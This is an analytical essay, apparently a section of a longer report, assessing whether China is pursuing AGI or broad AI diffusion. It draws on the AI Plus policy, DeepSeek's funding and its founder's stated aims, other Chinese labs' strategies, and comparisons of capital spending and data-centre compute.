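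State buyers are supposed to be the first customers. MIIT asks leading companies and state-owned enterprises controlled by the central government to go first and open their operations to large-scale trials. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes stronger incentives in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The finance ministry has proposed that officials treat domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when comparing bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that run Chinese-made AI processors.

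Companies have responded without waiting for orders. Alibaba Cloud has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and built clusters from Chinese chips that serve more than 400 clients. The model developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because large public contracts already required it in practice. According to Sun, officials set the prices, and companies then find it cheapest to do what the state wants.

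The best-documented financial incentives reward the use of Chinese hardware. AI agents get vouchers, demonstration projects and publicity, while domestic chips get a price advantage and cheap electricity. These incentives therefore look more likely to make China independent of American suppliers than to achieve 70 percent penetration in any category.

### Why officials adopt, and over-adopt

Sheehan calls documents like the Opinions "call-and-response" policies. Leaders announce that a technology matters, and officials across the country respond with whatever projects they can manage, because visible action earns them better performance reviews and faster promotion. The plan doesn't specify who will do what or with how much money.

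In response to the 2017 AI plan, a police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Sheehan concedes that many such projects are individually wasteful. A campaign can still be worthwhile overall if the technology is useful enough, because it attracts money, students and start-ups at the same time.

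The waste is easiest to see in data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build them to meet regional targets, often without checking the power supply or the demand for computing. Adoption in name only is harder to measure. State-owned enterprises and local governments hurried to install DeepSeek's model in early 2025. A few months later the newsletter ChinAI, which Sheehan quotes, described the result as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

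The planners know about this. When the Opinions came out, an NDRC official promised to prevent "superficial or herd-like behavior", and MIIT warned against "rat race" competition, in which too many companies crowd into the same business. But the same officials will judge their subordinates by counts of agents and benchmark enterprises, so it's unclear whether the warnings will have much effect.

AI Plus takes its name and method from Internet Plus, a 2015 programme in which AI was only the eleventh item. Internet Plus coincided with a wave of companies that linked existing businesses to customers online, such as Meituan for restaurant meals and Didi for taxis. Sheehan watched it at close range and believes it had a real effect, but doubts that the method will work as well this time, for three reasons:

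- Local governments are much poorer. Government revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, largely because land sales collapsed.
- Private investors are warier after years of erratic regulation. Investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024.
- The work is harder. A nail salon could join a payment app in an afternoon, whereas a manufacturer that wants AI in its production process may have to reorganise the process.

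Sheehan also gives reasons for optimism. The richest cities, where AI companies cluster, still have money, and China's factories are close to its robot makers. The Opinions also give officials political cover to experiment, and they may nudge judges toward letting AI companies train on copyrighted work, at almost no cost to the state. Sheehan leans toward the pessimistic view but thinks China may well spread AI through its economy anyway, perhaps faster than America, thanks more to its entrepreneurs and an economic recovery than to the plan. Since then, several Chinese chip and model companies have raised money on the stock market, which weakens the point about investors.

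### What Beijing wants from it

The Party Central Committee's *Proposal on Drawing Up the 15th Five-Year Plan* says that employment and income growth are under "considerable pressure" and that demographic shifts pose new problems for the economy and for government.

AI Plus is meant to address each of these problems. China's population is ageing, so the State Council wants agents to work in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and AI to help care for the elderly and keep them company. Household demand is weak, so it wants people to buy AI phones, cars, robots and home devices, which may be one reason the headline target counts devices. In industry, it aims to raise productivity in the sectors China already has. Arcesati points out that Xi wants to keep mining, chemicals and basic manufacturing as the economy moves into newer fields, and that he expects AI to keep them competitive.

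China has struggled for several years to find work for its young graduates, and AI Plus could make this harder by spreading software that does office work. Sheehan considers the Opinions the highest-level Chinese document yet to address unemployment caused by AI. The State Council tells officials to assess the risk and steer innovation toward fields that create jobs. Drivers in Wuhan had already protested against Baidu's robotaxis, and Sheehan had heard that the NDRC was increasingly worried.

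None of the stated motives for AI Plus requires superintelligence. Someone who believes the race thesis could argue that AGI would solve the labour shortage more completely than any chatbot, but a government worried about unemployed graduates and angry taxi drivers has reasons to prefer AI that arrives gradually and that officials can direct toward particular jobs.

### How far adoption has got

Consumers have taken up AI quickly. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population, up 25.2 percentage points in a year. By May 2026, apps built around AI had 499 million monthly users, according to TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026), with ByteDance's Doubao far ahead at 382 million. The average user opened these apps about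 93 times a month for a total of 183 minutes, or roughly two minutes a visit, which suggests quick questions more than long pieces of work.

Figures for industry are much less consistent. On 1 December 2026 Xinhua cited NDRC data showing that AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries had passed 80 percent. In August the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) had put AI adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent. A jump from 30 to 80 percent in a few months is not credible, so the two numbers must measure different things. The NDRC figure could count every industry where anyone uses AI at all. Xinhua does not define the rate, and until someone does, the 30 percent figure is more informative because it at least counts companies.

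China has more than 30,000 basic-level smart factories and, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), more than 10,000 advanced-level ones, where AI inspects products, monitors production and diagnoses faults. Much of this AI could be specialised machine vision unconnected to large language models.

Low use of cloud computing is a weakness for the initiative, because companies usually get the newest AI by renting it from a cloud provider. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank that puts cloud use in China at about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. State-owned enterprises and government agencies have preferred to keep servers on their own premises. This spreads the limited supply of AI chips across many small data centres, which use them less efficiently than a big provider would. The Five-Year Plan aims to build up public cloud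 services, partly for this reason.

Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that AI adoption in manufacturing is held back less by weak models than by factories' strict data and reliability requirements, differences between production lines, and the high cost of repeating projects at scale. Arcesati suggests judging the programme by output per worker, which no official target measures, instead of by the number of robots.

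### Other races, and where the scarce resources go

Kyle Chan argues that China is racing, but not mainly toward AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes competition in efficiency, adoption and physical integration. To improve efficiency, Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip by using mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. To increase adoption, they give models away so that developers build on them, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Physical integration means putting AI in cars, phones, delivery drones, robotaxis and humanoid robots, where China's low-cost manufacturing is a large advantage.

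Chan attributes these choices to necessity as well as policy. Chinese companies have less money than American ones and cannot buy as many advanced chips, so they compete where chips matter less. This makes the argument less useful for predicting what China would do after a Western ban, because a company that works on efficiency for lack of chips might well turn to scale if it got them. Chan's account fits both the diffusion thesis and a version of the race thesis in which AGI is out of reach for now.

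Money, chips, talent and officials' attention are all scarce in China, and Sheehan expects AI Plus to be the Party's largest effort to mobilise them for AI in the coming years. The Opinions do not present AGI as the source of the changes they promise, and contain relatively little on frontier models. Sheehan infers that applications probably remain the Party's top priority. The analyst Julian Gewirtz has asked whether the public emphasis on applications could be meant to hide work on AGI, and Sheehan accepts that nobody can rule this out.

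I find the inference convincing about what officials focus on, but less so about how chips are used. By Sheehan's account, the targets are gestures and the local governments that should fund the programme are short of cash. If AI Plus directs little money, it is weak evidence of how AI money is spent. Companies train most of China's leading models, and they decide for themselves how to divide their chips between research and serving customers.

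The planners also never presented AGI and applied AI as alternatives. The Opinions call for new model architectures and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A separate part of the Five-Year Plan, on frontier science, lists high-performance AI chips and, among the brain-science projects, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". AI Plus shows that deployment gets the most political energy, but not that Beijing has given up on these other goals.

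### Whether deployment feeds the frontier

The Jamestown Foundation argues that deployment and frontier research support each other, which is a good reply to the points above. An NDRC official made the same claim, describing a "two-way empowerment" in which research supports applications and demand for applications drives breakthroughs, but gave no figures. The Five-Year Plan likewise presents valuable applications as a driver of model upgrades. The claim needs to be checked separately for data, revenue and chips.

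Deployment produces data, and MIIT wants companies to organise their records into datasets, train models on them and use the better models to collect more data. But most of what a steelworks or cement kiln records is useful mainly for running steelworks and kilns, and would do little to speed up recursive self-improvement. Data from robots and cars matters more if AGI turns out to need experience of the physical world, as some Chinese scientists expect.

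The case for revenue is weaker. Arcesati notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, a hospital can run one on its own servers without paying the lab that trained it. MIIT promotes "all-in-one machines", which are servers sold with a model already installed, and much of the money from those sales presumably goes to the server maker. If customers moved to the cloud, big providers that also build models, such as Alibaba, would collect more of the money.

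Demand from factories may not do much to advance model research either. If Yang is right that model quality isn't what holds manufacturers back, they will want reliability, lower prices and engineers who understand their machines. The exception is AI for science, which the State Council put first among its six fields, because researchers looking for new drugs or materials can use the most capable models available.

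The reply is strongest on chips, though only over several years. In the short run, applied AI competes with model training, since a chip that is answering a ministry's questions is not training a new model, and the scattered data centres Schaefer describes tie up chips that a laboratory could use. Over time, procurement discounts and cheap electricity bring Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba customers they might not win on quality alone, and the income helps them improve their designs. Moving users from private server rooms to public clouds would also gather chips into larger pools, where a company could more easily find enough for a big training run.

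## What Chinese AI companies say and do about AGI

State plans let companies decide what to train, so whether China builds AGI depends heavily on the people who run and finance its AI labs. Of these people, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng has explained his aims most fully.

### DeepSeek's four-hour meeting

DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026. That May, Liang spent about four hours online with prospective investors, most of whom had never met him. In late July, a purported transcript of the meeting spread across Chinese social media. DeepSeek has not authenticated it. Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified it and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions.

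The gist of the leak is solid, though, because reporters had heard it beforehand. On 22 May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. A month later, a source told Jiang and Chen (*How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*) that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. In June, Liu's *DeepSeek Financing Story* (2026) reported almost the same remark.

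The wording and the numbers are less certain. In Liu's version of one remark, Liang supposes that AGI will account for 20 percent of GDP. The figure is 10 percent in Kong (2026), *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* ("150 billion yuan in six months: capital chases the 'technological idealist' Liang Wenfeng"), a profile in China Entrepreneur magazine. In both versions, his point is that a company that tries to keep too much of that wealth for itself will fail.

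The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated part of the question-and-answer session. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek builds its models first for its own researchers, and only then for everyone else. If a new model speeds up the researchers' work, they finish the next one sooner, and he considers this the fastest route to AGI. He said that AI cannot yet do the work without people. He does not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he expects progress to stop being linear as AI takes on more of the research. He also sees no ceiling yet to what larger language models can do.

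Liang sees "continual learning" as the main unsolved problem. Today's models learn while a company trains them, largely from data that people have prepared, and change little afterwards. An AI agent that spends a month on a job does not get better at it as a new employee would. Liang wants to solve this first because he thinks general intelligence would then follow easily, whereas building it by hand is tiring and takes enormous amounts of labelled data. He admitted that nobody has a method that works. He compared the search to a lucky dip, since anyone can try it and it takes ideas more than chips. In the meantime, he said, half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data.

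Liang showed little interest in consumers. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told the investors that in 2025 DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products, and kept them only because the users were so loyal. DeepSeek still sells no subscriptions, Kong reports. Its income comes from its API, which other companies pay to use its models in their software. Liang sets the API price so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months. He believes that doubling the price would barely reduce use and would nearly double revenue. He said his staff were delighted when DeepSeek once cut a model's price by three-quarters.

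Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, identifies "restraint" as the idea Liang kept returning to. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) adds that Liang does not want DeepSeek to become the next ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. But he thinks API sales alone could support a listed company if technical progress stopped.

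Liang is plainly trying to build AGI, but it is less clear that he is racing, if that means his main motive is to get there first. ChinaTalk found that he did not sound rushed. His researchers rarely work overtime and choose their own projects for about half their hours. He expects America to stay ahead for now, and he gives his models away, which suggests he is not seeking a decisive advantage.

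This offers little reassurance to supporters of a Western ban. Someone who is building AGI at a steady pace for its own sake has no reason to stop when his competitors do. ChinaTalk also noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, so anyone trying to persuade him on safety grounds would have to start from scratch.

### Who paid for DeepSeek and who controls it

The first round closed in June 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan, or more than $7 billion, at a valuation of nearly 400 billion yuan. Liang led it with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, although according to early reports a state semiconductor fund was expected to lead. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, put in about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

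Zimubang's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) ("DeepSeek reportedly prepares to list as China's top AI firms raise money at a furious pace") explains how Liang kept control of DeepSeek. Most outside investors put their money into a partnership that Liang runs, which then bought DeepSeek shares. They are entitled to part of the profits but cannot vote on what DeepSeek does. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which owns its stake directly and can vote. Bloomberg estimated that Liang held about 78 percent of the company afterwards. According to Liu, Liang cared most about the condition that investors must not poach his staff or encourage them to start their own companies.

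Liang suspended DeepSeek's second funding round after the transcript leaked, partly out of frustration at the leak, and later resumed it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found in company records that the new investors hold 17.3 percent through another partnership. The company is now valued at about 615 billion yuan, and earlier reports put the sum raised at about 105 billion yuan. If Liang has sold no shares, he still owns roughly 65 percent.

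Liang told the investors that the government would not give him a cent. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's shareholders, who now include the national AI fund and two state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom. ChinaTalk interprets the remark as a promise to be careful with money. Either way, Beijing has invested in a company whose founder puts AGI first. Supporters of the diffusion thesis can answer that DeepSeek also supplies hospitals and ministries with cheap open models and is helping make Huawei's chips usable, and that either would be reason enough for a state fund to invest. But the state has evidently not objected to his AGI goal.

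### The other laboratories

Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, comes closest to DeepSeek. Its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor at Tsinghua University. In January 2026 he spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu and the university organised. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated much of it. Tang said that AGI takes long and patient investment. He also warned that the gap with America might be widening, since American companies keep their best models closed, and said that Chinese developers who celebrated their open models were partly making themselves feel good. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, he halted his laboratory's work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two older branches of AI in which it had an international reputation, and moved everyone to large language models.

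Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, made the summit's most direct case against stopping work on AGI. He said that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. He credited the idea to a conversation with Kimi. Moonshot has acted on this view with large training runs, including a stable one for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. To make such runs feasible, it changed its training method to get about twice as much out of each piece of text.

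MiniMax, a third start-up, is widely regarded by its Chinese peers as purely commercial. But its chief executive, Yan Junjie, says AGI must be multimodal, and the company has long built multimodal models.

The large internet companies have other businesses to protect. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), has the most ambitious stated goal in the industry. American opponents of a ban cite his roadmap to superintelligence and his plan to spend more than $53 billion. Alibaba's own researchers have described the work more modestly. Lin Junyang, who led its Qwen models at the time, told the January summit that meeting customers' orders already consumed the vast majority of his team's computing power, while American laboratories put huge amounts into next-generation research. Asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, he said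 20 percent, and called that optimistic.

ByteDance describes world models, AI systems that predict how an environment will change, as one path to AGI. It has invested more heavily in them than most of its Chinese competitors have. Its best-known AI product is still the chatbot Doubao.

Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI to lead research. Yao told the summit that most people do not need a very strong model most of the time, and that most people in China use a chatbot as a better search engine. He thinks Chinese teams can reproduce almost anything within months once somebody has shown that it works, but that too few of them will attempt problems that may have no solution, such as continual learning. If he is right, a Western halt would be a problem for Chinese laboratories, because they would lose the proven results they reproduce. Tencent has also invested in DeepSeek, which does attempt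 such problems. It was the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first funding round and joint largest in the second.

### The doubters

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian reports that many AI governance researchers in China think only DeepSeek, and perhaps now Z.ai, is really pursuing AGI. She also cites two prominent people who think pursuing it is a mistake. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for China's AI development strategy, considers delivering AI to everyone more important than pursuing a grand narrative. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, says Americans want AGI to answer philosophical questions about humans and superhumans, while China wants AI to solve practical problems of development.

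In May 2024, when some American executives were predicting AGI within a few years, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, told a technology conference in Paris that it was more than ten years away. That summer he urged Chinese companies to stop competing over models and compete over applications. He took these positions even though Baidu had been the first big Chinese company to show a chatbot after ChatGPT.

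Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded the start-up 01.AI in 2023 to build its own large models. In January 2025 he announced that it would stop trying to build the very largest ones. Much of the training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud, and the company turned to smaller models and business customers.

None of these four can settle what China wants. Huawei sells equipment to factories, ports and telephone companies, so Ren's view of AI also describes his market well. Lee's retreat shows what a start-up could afford in 2025, but little about whether he would have continued with more money. Liang expects others to follow Lee. He told the investors that China has far too many companies building basic models and that three or four will survive. Huawei supplies companies pursuing AGI, whatever Ren thinks of that goal, and has reportedly set aside 16,000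 of its Ascend 950 chips for DeepSeek.

Still, the doubters run or advise some of China's most important technology institutions, and nobody in Beijing seems to have punished them for calling AGI a distraction. If China's leadership had made AGI a national mission, someone in Ren's position would probably talk about it differently.

### A loop through the physical world

Many Chinese scientists who do want AGI expect to reach it by a route that differs from the one American laboratories favour. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, has given the shortest description, and Qian finds its parts all over Chinese discussion of AI. It works as a loop:

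1. Engineers build a "brain", a model that understands language, images and sound. It includes a world model, so that it can predict what an action will do before taking it. A language model predicts the next word, and a world model predicts the next state of the surroundings.
2. They give the brain a body, usually a robot, so that it can act.
3. The robot tries something, and the world responds. The cup lifts, slips or breaks.
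4. The system compares the result with its prediction and uses the difference as a training signal to adjust the model. Then it tries again.

The argument for the loop is that text is limited. Eddie Wu says that even a vast fixed collection of data contains only what people have already expressed, so a model that learns from it alone cannot improve itself indefinitely. The physical world keeps producing new data, in more variety than any simulation. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began studying embodied AI in the 1980s, sees three stages, in which language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots interact with the physical one. He thinks researchers went wrong by assuming that thought can exist without a body.

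Alibaba has released a robot model called RynnBrain, and Ant Group, its financial affiliate, has published another that it explicitly describes as a step toward AGI. Local governments pay for training centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some of them remotely controlled by people. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed Xi's Politburo session on AI in April 2025, thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

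The American version of the loop, recursive self-improvement through automated coding, runs inside data centres, so it doesn't have to wait for robots to perform physical tasks. Its speed depends on computing power and on how much of a researcher's job software can do.

The Chinese theory that intelligence comes from factories and robots is convenient for a country that has many of both but too few advanced chips. Qian makes this point, and adds that the American theory suits a country with plenty of chips and less manufacturing. She thinks the Chinese belief is sincere as well as convenient. That seems fair in the case of Zhang Bo, who held it decades before anyone restricted chip exports to China.

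Liang does not share this theory, which is its greatest weakness as a guide to Chinese behaviour. According to ChinaTalk, he told investors that world models are irrelevant to raising intelligence, at least for now. He does think that AI will end up in bodies, because most people need help mainly with housework, travel and other physical labour. But he reverses the theory's order, holding that AI should first learn to improve itself and can then design the robots. This puts DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory most committed to AGI, on something close to the American route. In August 2026 it bought a stake in Unitree, a maker of humanoid robots, but the 141 million yuan it paid was less than 0.3 percent of what it had just raised.

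### Self-improvement without the name

Other Chinese companies are also on that route, but they mostly don't talk about it. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its peers consider the company least interested in AGI, announced that AI was writing 80 percent of the new code added to its shared codebase. MiniMax did not mention recursive self-improvement, and wrote only that it was close to "infinite agent scaling".

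The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster research becomes. Suppose writing code takes up half of a researcher's week, and AI does 80 percent of it instantly. The researcher saves 40 percent of the week and works about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large gain but not a runaway process, and the real gain is probably smaller because people still have to check the code and experiments still have to wait for chips. For progress to become a runaway process, the time spent deciding what to try and judging the results would also have to shrink. Yao Shunyu told the January summit that Claude, Anthropic's model, was already writing 95 percent of its own project's code. He called this self-learning and expected it to bring gradual change rather than a sudden leap.

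In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that records what AI agents do when they use software tools in real tasks and feeds the records straight back into the model's training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop". It also reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network architectures, or basic designs for models, in two days without human help. That is less valuable than it sounds, because the expensive part is training the designs at scale to find out whether any beats those already in use. But an automated search for better models is what American laboratories mean by the early stages of recursive self-improvement.

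The institute described this work in the terms of AI Plus. Qian does not think the institute or MiniMax was hiding anything. Every software company wants to automate programming, whatever it believes about AGI, and a state laboratory has good reason to describe its research in terms of the current state programme. Counting how often Chinese documents mention AGI or self-improvement will therefore miss some of the most relevant research, and some AI Plus money may be funding that research.

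The laboratories' announcements in the autumn of 2026 follow the same pattern. On 17 October DeepSeek released an updated model, V4.1 Flash, trained partly on feedback that the model generated itself, and reported that it had become better at building whole software projects from scratch. If a model can grade its own work, the company needs fewer people to label data, which half of its core researchers were doing in May. MiniMax, Moonshot and another start-up, StepFun, also released models around then, and Kong notes that all were aiming at complex tasks and agents. The companies advertise these models as tools for customers, but their own engineers can use them too.

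DeepSeek is the exception to this silence. Kong says the first purpose of DeepSeek's models is to speed up the company's own AGI research, and uses the English abbreviation RSI (recursive self-improvement).

### Which signals cost something

In China, using the term "AGI" is by itself almost no evidence of trying to build it. Shanghai has a bar called AGI Bar. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines a community website called "Way to AGI", which had attracted more than two million visitors. Among hundreds of documents, Qian found two that discuss AGI as a concept. Most of the others teach people to build simple AI products and make money from them.

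Founders who want to list their companies have better reasons to talk about AGI. On 17 June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange issued guidance for developers of large AI models. According to Zimubang, unprofitable developers can list if they have at least one model in wide use and either have achieved breakthroughs in core technology or lead national AI projects. Ambitious research is therefore a selling point with both the exchange and investors. Zhipu and MiniMax have already listed in Hong Kong and have started the process of listing on the mainland, Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, and DeepSeek is preparing to file in Shanghai. Zhang Peng described his loop shortly before Zhipu's listing.

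Tang's remark about the widening gap, Lin's 20 percent estimate and Liang's admission that nobody knows how to solve continual learning deserve more weight because they were bad publicity for the speakers' companies. They suggest that the three men take the technical problem seriously and do not expect to win soon.

The actions that best show a company's commitment to AGI are sacrifices that a company indifferent to AGI would not make. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has made several, and the earliest is the most convincing. According to Fortune (2025), he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, which acquaintances took to be an eccentric hobby. He talked of building a 10,000-chip cluster but could not explain its purpose to a business partner beyond saying that it would change the game. At the time, there was no chatbot boom to profit from and no investor to impress. He later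 passed up consumer revenue and provided two-fifths of the money in his company's funding round.

The later signs of DeepSeek's commitment to AGI are weaker than they look. Equipment that pays for itself in ten months is a good business by most standards, and low prices also win customers from competitors. The 20 billion yuan bought shares that secured the founder's control and have since risen in value by roughly a quarter. Even the work on continual learning costs little, by the founder's own account, because it needs so few chips. Most of the researchers' daily effort goes into data and coding agents, much as it would at a company that cared only about revenue. But DeepSeek did give up the chance to be a big consumer company and the higher prices it could have charged.

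Judged by what they have given up or committed, and with their slogans set aside, the companies rank roughly like this:

| Company | Best evidence of a serious AGI effort | Main reason for doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chips bought in 2021; revenue declined; founder's own money | Its prices still earn a good return | Strong |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Dropped successful research for large models in 2019 | Depends on state customers; AGI talk before listing | Fairly strong |
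| Moonshot | Trillion-parameter training run | Listing planned for early 2027 | Moderate |
| Alibaba | Investment plan of more than $53 billion | Customers use most of the computing power | Moderate |
| MiniMax | AI writes 80 percent of new code | Any software company would want this | Weak |
| ByteDance | Heavy investment in world models | They also serve its video and consumer products | Weak |
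| Tencent | Largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first round | Its own focus is consumer services | Weak |
| Baidu, Huawei, 01.AI | None beyond building or supplying models | Their founders have doubted or abandoned the goal | Very weak |

Alibaba is the hardest company to classify because its spending plan is large enough to fund a serious attempt at AGI, but a cloud company would build many of the same data centres just to rent them out. Lin's account suggests that renting came first, at least in January 2026. Turning customers away to free chips for research would be a clear sign that this had changed, though American laboratories with far more chips also find that difficult.

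DeepSeek's position will get harder to hold after it lists. Until now Liang has answered to investors who mostly cannot vote and who agreed in advance to wait. Public shareholders can sell when they lose patience, and his staff will own shares whose price moves every day. He told the May meeting that he could both satisfy the capital markets and pursue AGI. If DeepSeek starts charging consumers, or raises its API prices to what he believes the market would bear, that will be better evidence of its priorities than anything in the transcript.

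## What spending and chips reveal about China's priorities

American opponents of a superintelligence ban cite Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as evidence that China is racing. Kyle Chan of Brookings used the same plan to show how far behind China is. His April 2026 testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, compared it with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend that year.

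Neither use of the number is quite fair. The $53 billion covers Alibaba alone over three years, while the $650 billion covers four companies over one year. Alibaba has also spent faster than planned. Its capital expenditure was 67.8 billion yuan in the quarter to June 2026 and 50.5 billion in the quarter to September, the latter up 60 percent from a year earlier (Rao 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, "Cloud profits double as Alibaba's quarterly capital spending reaches 50.477 billion yuan"). The six-month total is about $17.6 billion, roughly what the plan allowed for a full year.

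Other Chinese companies have increased their spending too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the combined capital expenditure of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three spent more cash than they brought in. The total excludes ByteDance, a private company that SemiAnalysis considers the largest spender.

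### The gap after scaling

How large the gap looks depends on whether spending is measured in dollars or as a share of GDP. The table below annualizes the latest figures. It assumes that ByteDance spends at least as much per quarter as Alibaba's roughly $10 billion in the June quarter, and it uses rough GDP figures of $31 trillion for America and $20 trillion for China.

| Measure | America | China | Gap |
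|---|---|---|---|
| One company, as planned | $162 billion (average of the four) | $18 billion (Alibaba) | 9 times |
| One company, at the 2026 pace | $162 billion | $35 billion (Alibaba) | 4.6 times |
| The same, as a share of revenue | 35 to 40 percent | 22 percent | Under 2 times |
| Largest companies together | $650 billion (four) | $120 billion (four, with ByteDance) | 5.4 times |
| The same, as a share of GDP | 2.1 percent | 0.6 percent | 3.5 times |

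The revenue row uses Alibaba's sales of 271.5 billion yuan in the September quarter and 268.95 billion yuan in the June quarter. The June figure comes from TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). The four American companies had roughly $1.6 trillion in revenue in 2025, and the lower percentage allows for some growth since then.

The unscaled gap is the better measure of what China can build, because training a large model takes a certain number of chips regardless of the size of the economy paying for them. Spending relative to income is a better guide to how much a company cares about AI. By that measure, Alibaba is not far behind the American companies, and it is straining to keep up. In the September quarter, its operations generated 15.7 billion yuan of cash, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, less than a third of what it spent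 on capital equipment.

These capital expenditure figures include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They also miss much of the infrastructure Chinese companies use, which they often rent. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre space, and computing power rented abroad counts as an operating cost.

High spending doesn't show that a company is aiming at AGI, either. Alibaba attributes its increased spending to growing customer demand, more expensive components and the need for more general-purpose processors for AI agents. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI equipment to pay for itself within three years, which suggests that Alibaba sees it as an ordinary commercial investment.

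### What the state's money may buy

In January 2025 the Bank of China, a large state-owned commercial bank, announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the Believer cites this as proof of commitment because every major ministry attended the launch. The Skeptic compares the annual average of $28 billion with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI.

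The terms of the bank's financing matter more than the total. The bank offers loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity, so much of the money has to be paid back. Companies may use it for chips, data and algorithms, but also for robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. The bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight designated data-centre hubs as a priority, so some of the money will probably pay for large clusters. But state bankers tend to avoid risk, which makes research projects with no known route to success poor candidates for loans.

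Chan names robots and other embodied AI as a key target of a new $138 billion national fund meant to steer venture capital. The "Big Fund", started in 2014, put $47 billion into semiconductors in its third round. Chan calls China's effort to make its own chips "Manhattan Project-like", the same comparison a US commission made when it urged Congress to fund a race to AGI.

None of the funds on this list was set up to train a frontier model. But a Chinese AGI programme would need better domestic chips more than anything else, so investing in them through the Big Fund would make sense whether or not AGI is the goal.

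### The largest data centres

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI computing, used satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each roof and calculated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the racks.

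*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site is running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip used as a common unit of computing power, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Of the other Chinese sites Cottier and Bye examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

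Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that the campus has cost about $6.4 billion so far. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

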